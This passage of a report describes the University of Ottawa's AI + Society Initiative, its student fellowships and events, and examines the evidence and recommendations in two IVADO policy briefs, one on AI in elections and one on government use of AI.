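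Costa dos Anjos rejects the idea that rules and innovation are opposed, and he does not argue for weak regulation. He reasons that clear rules can help a start-up attract investors and cost less than repairing a harmful product later. He also accepts that national laws must be compatible enough for trade, and this complicates his argument. A country that imports most of its AI may have little power to make foreign suppliers follow unusual rules, and suppliers that already comply with EU law will prefer similar rules elsewhere. He does not identify which parts of the AI Act such a country should keep and which it should change.

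### What students can do

The Initiative offers research experience and funding, while the university's faculties grant degrees. For example, Seval and Gadoni Canaan are doctoral candidates in the Faculty of Law who hold fellowships from the Initiative. The table shows which opportunities are publicly documented, based mainly on the university's list of people as of November 2025.

| Opportunity | Evidence that it ran |
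|---|---|
| Technoships for first-year law students | Named fellows in 2021, 2022 and 2023 |
| Student fellowships | Named fellows from 2022 on, three of them listed as current |
| Doctoral fellowships | Two current fellows, in health care and inclusion, and a visitor in 2023 |
| Postdoctoral fellowships | Seven named fellows between 2020 and 2023 |
| Poster session | Held at the 2023 conference |
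| Training abroad | Promised since 2020, with no named participant |

Technoships are short research internships run by the Centre for Law, Technology and Society. A student joins a professor's research team in the winter term for 50 to 60 hours, including seminars on literature reviews, legal citation and data management, and receives a $1,000 bursary, or about $17 to $20 an hour. The Centre welcomed 49 students in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 53 in 2023. The University of Ottawa lists 34 of these 138 students, about a quarter, under the Initiative. The Centre did not offer Technoships in 2023–24, and the University of Ottawa said it was working to relaunch them. It is unclear whether it has.

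Some students went on to longer-term work. Samantha Hills and Jordan Spears started as Technoship fellows in 2023 and later worked on the First Nations directory. Kimberley Paradis held a Technoship and a student fellowship, then became the Initiative's research coordinator.

The Initiative promised two postdoctoral fellows at its launch and has appointed seven. Three of them held Alex Trebek fellowships: Michael Da Silva in health care, Mascha Gugganig in environment, and Blair Peruniak in environmental justice. None of the seven fellowships ran past 2023. The university lists Jennie Day, a postdoctoral fellow at its robotics and AI ethics lab, as a current affiliate.

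The poster session was open to students and junior researchers from any university, working in English or French. They gave very short talks, then discussed their posters with the audience. The University of Ottawa offered IDRC fellowships covering travel, accommodation and registration for presenters from low- and middle-income countries. In his notice, Martin-Bariteau also promised a poster award, but the university's accounts of the conference do not mention a winner.

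As of June 2026, the University of Ottawa was still promising students experience "locally and abroad". It described a network that included Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Africa, and planned to support training for Canadians there. Most of the recorded international travel has been to Ottawa, by conference speakers and visitors such as Ana Andrijevic, the visiting doctoral fellow in 2023. Students who want a placement abroad may want to ask whether one exists.

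### Events in 2025 and 2026

The Centre organized the events on record for these years, apart from launches for the Initiative's policy briefs. On 3 October 2025 it held an alumni conference, which the University of Ottawa's *Shaping Technology for Society Conference* describes as a celebration of 25 years of technology law at the university. Graduates working in academia, civil society, government, private practice and industry spoke on five panels. One speaker, Chauntae De Gannes, had held an AI + Society Technoship fellowship, a 60-hour internship, in 2021 and was now an associate at the law firm Aird & Berlis.

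The University of Ottawa's *AI and the Future of the Legal Profession* announced a free lunchtime talk for students that the Centre scheduled for 28 September 2026. Wolfgang Alschner, an Ottawa law professor who uses data science to study law, was to interview Kelly Elliott, the chief operating officer of the business law firm McMillan. The topics included how junior lawyers use generative AI and how it affects their training.

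In 2026, the Centre was also recruiting two or three researchers for one-year positions with Martin-Bariteau's research chair, at $60,000 to $75,000 a year, according to the University of Ottawa's *Opportunities* page. The positions were for work on the governance of quantum technologies, not AI.

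## The policy briefs on elections and government

The Initiative gives its most international policy advice in the Global Policy Briefs on AI, a joint series with IVADO. Martin-Bariteau leads the series with Catherine Régis, who directs IVADO's work on social innovation and international policy. They have published two briefs, a February 2025 brief on elections and a March 2026 brief on public administration, each with four recommendations.

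### A week in Rome

Régis and Martin-Bariteau bring a small group of specialists to Rome for a week in December. The Società Italiana per l'Organizzazione Internazionale, an Italian institute for international affairs, hosts them. Before the first brief came out, IVADO (2025) said the participants would study a dossier on the theme, build a consensus and write the brief together. Neither brief records disagreement within the group, so readers cannot tell which proposals were contested.

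The original plan was for two retreats a year, but the two briefs came from retreats a year apart, in December 2024 and December 2025. The partners translate the results. The first brief is available in nine languages, according to the University of Ottawa, and the second in eight, including Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo.

In *AI in the Ballot Box*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues credit the Fonds de recherche du Québec (Quebec's public research funder), CEIMIA (a Montreal centre for applied AI projects), and two research chairs that Régis and Martin-Bariteau hold. The federal Canada First Research Excellence Fund paid part of the cost, and Quebec's office in Rome helped organize the retreat. The University of Ottawa does not list the Fonds de recherche as a contributor to the second brief. Scotiabank is not listed as a funder of either brief. The funding amounts are not public.

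Seven people wrote the first brief and eight wrote the second. Four worked on both: Régis, Martin-Bariteau, Jake Okechukwu Effoduh of Toronto Metropolitan University, and Carlos Affonso Souza, who leads the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro. Some of the authors already knew the Initiative from its 2023 conference, where the University of Ottawa's schedule listed Martin-Bariteau and Célia Zolynski on the opening panel and Régis and Effoduh on a panel about medical devices. Both briefs carry a notice that the views are solely those of the authors.

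### The evidence on elections

The first brief followed a January 2025 report that IVADO and CEIMIA wrote for the general public. According to IVADO (2025), that report called for stronger election law, more transparency and testing from online platforms, civic education, and monitoring that involves civil society. The brief is aimed at governments, parties and electoral authorities, and it drops civic education for voters as a separate recommendation.

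Its main evidence comes from three countries. In Brazil, the Digital Forensic Research Lab found at least 75 cases in which local politicians or their supporters used AI to make images, audio or video in the six months before the October 2024 elections. Some of this material promoted candidates and some attacked opponents. Five female candidates were victims of deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put a real person into fake sexual images. There may have been many more cases that the lab did not find. The total combines ordinary promotion with abuse, and it does not measure any effect on votes.

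Romania's foreign intelligence service reported that Russia had tried to influence the 2024 presidential election by spreading propaganda and AI-generated content through a large network of accounts. The electoral authority also faced about 85,000 cyberattacks, and the Constitutional Court annulled the first round. Régis and colleagues write that Russia "presumably" organized the attacks with the help of AI. They infer this from AI's ability to help attackers write malware that gets past defences, which doesn't prove that these attackers used it. Two months later, in an open letter quoted in IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2025), Régis and Martin-Bariteau wrote without that qualification that AI had been used to attack the computer systems of Romanian electoral institutions.

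Near the end of Gabon's 2023 campaign, recordings allegedly of two opposition figures discussing strategy and outside support appeared online. The president accused the opposition of planning an uprising, while the opposition coalition called the recordings an "infamous use of AI". The brief does not establish whether they were fake. If they were genuine, the harm came from politicians using AI as an excuse, which a ban on deepfakes would not have stopped. Toronto Metropolitan University's *When AI meets the ballot box* (2026), an article about Effoduh's part in the brief, describes another case in Gabon, in which many people dismissed a real video of the president as a deepfake.

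### Four actions for elections

The first recommendation is that governments update their election laws, many of which predate generative AI. Governments should define terms such as "synthetic data", settle who is liable for breaches, and consider three mandatory rules: a ban on misleading AI-generated content meant to influence an election, a requirement that parties label AI-generated material, and a requirement that platforms label AI-generated political ads and remove harmful content. The rules should also cover chatbots, which can give voters the wrong polling place or invent a criminal record for a candidate.

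Later evidence supports this last point. In 2026 testimony to a House of Commons committee, summarized in CSDI's *House of Commons Testimony*, a University of British Columbia centre on democracy cited tests of AI services during the Scottish Parliament election. Demos, a British think tank, found factual errors in 34% of the responses, including wrong dates and candidates who did not exist.

The second recommendation is a code of conduct for political parties. A party that expects its rivals to use deceptive AI has a reason to do the same, and an agreement could stop the escalation. Parties would promise, among other things, to:

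- label any significant use of AI;
- avoid misleading content, fake accounts and manipulative bots, and refuse to amplify other people's;
- train staff and supporters;
- direct users of party chatbots to official election information;
- review their own use of AI after the vote.

Five Swiss parties made a similar commitment in 2023, and European parties endorsed a code for the 2024 European Parliament elections. In The Wire Report's *AI researchers call on governments to adopt safeguards ahead of elections*, Martin-Bariteau called a code the "most likely" measure before Canada's next election and perhaps the easiest. A code is also the easiest measure to break, because the proposal includes no penalty beyond parties calling out bad behaviour. Nor does a code bind foreign governments or anonymous supporters.

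Third, electoral authorities should put an independent team in charge of AI-related disruptions, with judicial oversight. The team would work during and between elections, publish a response plan, and rehearse it in simulations with platforms and the media. Martin-Bariteau told The Wire Report that countries without such a plan risk overreacting in a panic and restricting political expression. The team would include party representatives so that all sides consider its procedures fair. This could build trust, but those representatives would have to judge incidents that help or hurt their own parties.

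The fourth recommendation is to create an international body called the International AI Electoral Trustkeepers. Its experts would help countries that lack the skills to detect interference, and it would send rapid-response teams during elections. Governments could build it from an existing body such as the United Nations' Electoral Assistance Division. They would also agree on protocols for mutual legal assistance, through which countries collect evidence for one another's investigations, as they already do for cybercrime.

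The legal protocols are more practical than the Trustkeepers because they extend an existing system, whereas the Trustkeepers would need money, staff and permission to work inside a country during its election. The brief does not explain who could call the Trustkeepers in when the government is one side of the dispute. In Gabon, for example, the president was accusing his opponents based on the disputed recordings.

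### Bans and free speech

The proposed ban covers AI-generated images, audio and video that portray a candidate "falsely or misleadingly", and content that amplifies misinformation about a candidate or the electoral process. Régis and colleagues say new rules should be proportionate to the risk so that they do not significantly restrict political communication. They do not propose an exception for satire or a requirement that the creator intended to deceive.

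Canada has since passed a narrower ban. *An Act to amend the Canada Elections Act* (2026), which became law on 18 June 2026, makes it an offence to create or distribute an image likely to be mistaken for a candidate, party leader or election official. It also covers imitations of their voices and recordings that misrepresent what they said. The offence requires intent to mislead but not the use of AI, and it excludes anything "manifestly for the purpose of parody or satire".

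A critic of a candidate's spending plans might post an AI-generated picture of her throwing banknotes into a fire. Because she never burned any money, a strict regulator could call the picture misleading under the brief's wording. The Canadian law would allow a crude cartoon because nobody would mistake it for her. If the picture were realistic enough to be mistaken for her, prosecutors would still have to show that the critic meant to deceive people. The critic could also rely on the satire exception, but would have to establish that it applies.

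Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-25* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, accepts that some of the bill's offences may limit expression. It defends them on the grounds that they cover only intentional acts in narrow circumstances and typically affect "lower value expression" that contributes little to public debate. The statement is the government's case for its own bill, not a legal opinion on its constitutionality. Improve the News Foundation's *Canada Targets AI Deepfakes, Foreign Meddling in Elections* (2026) reports critics' view that the ban is broad enough to catch memes and cartoons. The bill's intent requirement answers much of that objection, which has more force against the brief's version because it has no such requirement.

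The case for a ban also depends on how much damage AI does. International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, concluded at the end of 2024 that there was still no indisputable evidence linking major AI-generated campaigns to election results. It suggested that the intense focus on AI disinformation had distracted from other risks. The brief, published about two months later, does not discuss this. Later comment from International IDEA deals with the spread of AI rather than its effect on votes. Fernández Gibaja (2025), in *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework*, reports after discussions in more than 70 countries that AI has entered elections whether or not institutions are ready.

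Some bans can be justified even if the evidence that AI content affects election results is weak. The women in Brazil were harmed whether or not they lost votes, and abuse of this kind can discourage other women from running. That harm alone can justify a law against impersonating or degrading real people. A general ban on misleading AI content restricts much more speech, so its supporters need better evidence that such content changes what voters believe or do.

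### How AI can amplify a government's problems

The second brief, by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, is about governments' own use of AI, which AIDA largely left out. *Governing with AI* argues that AI mostly amplifies what already exists. Bureaucracies use general rules to treat people equally, but the rules can outlive their purpose, and departments may not share information. A government that builds old rules and disconnected procedures into software will repeat the same mistakes faster and make them harder to see. For example, if a benefits office asks for the same document three times, AI can send the requests sooner, but the claimant would be better off if the office asked once.

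The authors also warn against waiting until AI is free of risk, because public services would fall further behind private ones and lose more public confidence. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to redesign a process before automating it, since a redesign can take years. To address this, they suggest starting with small projects.

The first of their four actions is to start with a problem people have, such as slow or inconsistent decisions, rather than a tool such as a chatbot. A department would choose measures of success, redesign the service, and only then consider automation. Public servants would help design the system because they know the informal workarounds that keep a service going when the official procedure fails. The department would expand the pilots that work and abandon the rest.

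Next, governments should build their own capacity. Staff need to know when a system is likely to fail and what to do when it does. Each government should also consider a central support team of technical, legal and front-line specialists to assess risks, run pilots, and step in when a department needs to correct or withdraw a system. The authors observe that private companies attract AI specialists with better pay and careers, but do not recommend changing public-sector pay or hiring. Training alone may not be enough, since newly trained staff can leave too.

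The third action is to buy AI collectively. A small country has little power to make a large American or Chinese supplier open its system to inspection. Several governments negotiating together, as some have done for vaccines, could insist on audit rights, information about training data, and the ability to move their data to another supplier. They could also share tools, and the brief gives the example of X-Road, an Estonian-led system that 20 countries use to exchange data between institutions. A vaccine works much the same way everywhere, but a benefits system has to follow each country's law, so joint buying suits standard contract terms and common components better than complete systems.

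The authors prefer a mix of public infrastructure and several private suppliers. They think that having governments build everything themselves would slow innovation and create new points of failure. The "made-in-Canada" white paper favours public ownership more strongly and proposes a government-owned cloud.

### One refused claim and the Trust Stack

The fourth action is a "Trust Stack", a set of safeguards in three layers: information, conflict resolution and oversight. Suppose a man claims unemployment benefits after losing two part-time jobs. An AI system compares his claim with employers' records, finds a mismatch and flags possible fraud, and the office refuses the claim.

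The information layer should already have been in place. Before using the system, the office would have completed an algorithmic impact assessment and published the results. A public register would list the system's purpose, data sources and known limitations, and the refusal letter would state plainly that the office had used AI, and how. The man might learn from the register that the system makes more mistakes when employers report late, but he would still need the reasons for his own refusal. The proposal leaves much of that to administrative law, which is meant to support the whole stack.

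The conflict resolution layer would give him a way to object. He could complain to a help desk or an AI ombudsperson, or use an "AI objection" to cancel the automated decision and have a person reconsider it. Objecting could not put him at a procedural disadvantage, and if the office had made a mistake, the law would make clear who was liable. The authors take the AI objection from the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, citing its 2021 AI strategy, but give no figures on how often people have used it or won.

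The oversight layer is meant to find problems that a single claimant cannot see. A body with members from civil society, universities, industry and unions would monitor the system. It might notice that people with two employers won most of their objections, and press the office to correct the matching process. Legal protection would let an employee or security researcher report the fault safely.

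Most people in his position today would have less help. According to Régis and colleagues, only 35 countries have frameworks for redress when a government AI system harms someone. The stack also has a weak point in the middle, because a reviewer who sees the fraud flag may simply agree with it. Régis and colleagues do not say whether the reviewer should decide without seeing the system's result.

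### Three figures in the second brief

The best-known figure in the brief is that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other projects. The brief takes it from a 2025 report by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, and also refers readers to an MIT report on AI in business. It does not define failure or give a separate rate for governments. The figure supports a general warning that AI projects often disappoint, but it cannot show that four out of five government projects fail or that poor institutions are the reason. IVADO's *Governing with AI* (2026), the press release for the brief, repeats the figure without naming a source.

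The brief gives a more concrete figure for Michigan, where AI falsely accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Its source is a 2024 Tech Policy Press article arguing that AI cannot solve government waste, not a court record or an audit. The case is good evidence that an automated system can harm many people before anyone stops it. On its own, it does not show that the system amplified an older problem, because the brief does not compare the system with how Michigan handled fraud before.

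The Spanish figure comes from a 2024 New York Times investigation of a system that scores the risk to victims of gender-based violence. Police followed the score in 95% of cases. The authors treat this as overreliance, but the percentage alone cannot prove it, because officers might have reached the same conclusions themselves. To show overreliance, a researcher would need to know how often officers accepted scores that other evidence contradicted. The figure does show that human review rarely changed the result, which is a good reason to doubt that adding a human reviewer is enough.

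### Whether anyone has used the briefs

No government, party or electoral body appears to have adopted a recommendation from the elections brief or cited it as a reason for acting. Toronto Metropolitan University claims that the brief has had international "uptake, including interest from Canadian policymakers", but does not name them. Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, co-signed the April 2025 open letter, which repeated the four actions. The heads of IVADO and CEIMIA, which had published and helped fund the brief, also signed the letter.

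Canada's deepfake law is the closest match to a recommendation, but the idea predates the brief. Canada's chief electoral officer, Stéphane Perrault, raised deepfakes with a House of Commons committee studying an earlier election bill, which lapsed in January 2025, a month before the brief came out. The Saskatchewan radio station CKOM reported that he also recommended extending the impersonation offence to manipulated voices and images. In the Senate, a supporter of the 2026 bill traced it to reports by Perrault and the elections commissioner and to the public inquiry into foreign interference. The brief may have added to the pressure for a law, but the public record does not show that it did.

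The second brief has had less time to reach readers, and neither IVADO nor the University of Ottawa names a government that has acted on it. The Canadian government launched its public register of federal AI systems in November 2025, before the authors met in Rome, so the register was not a response to the brief.
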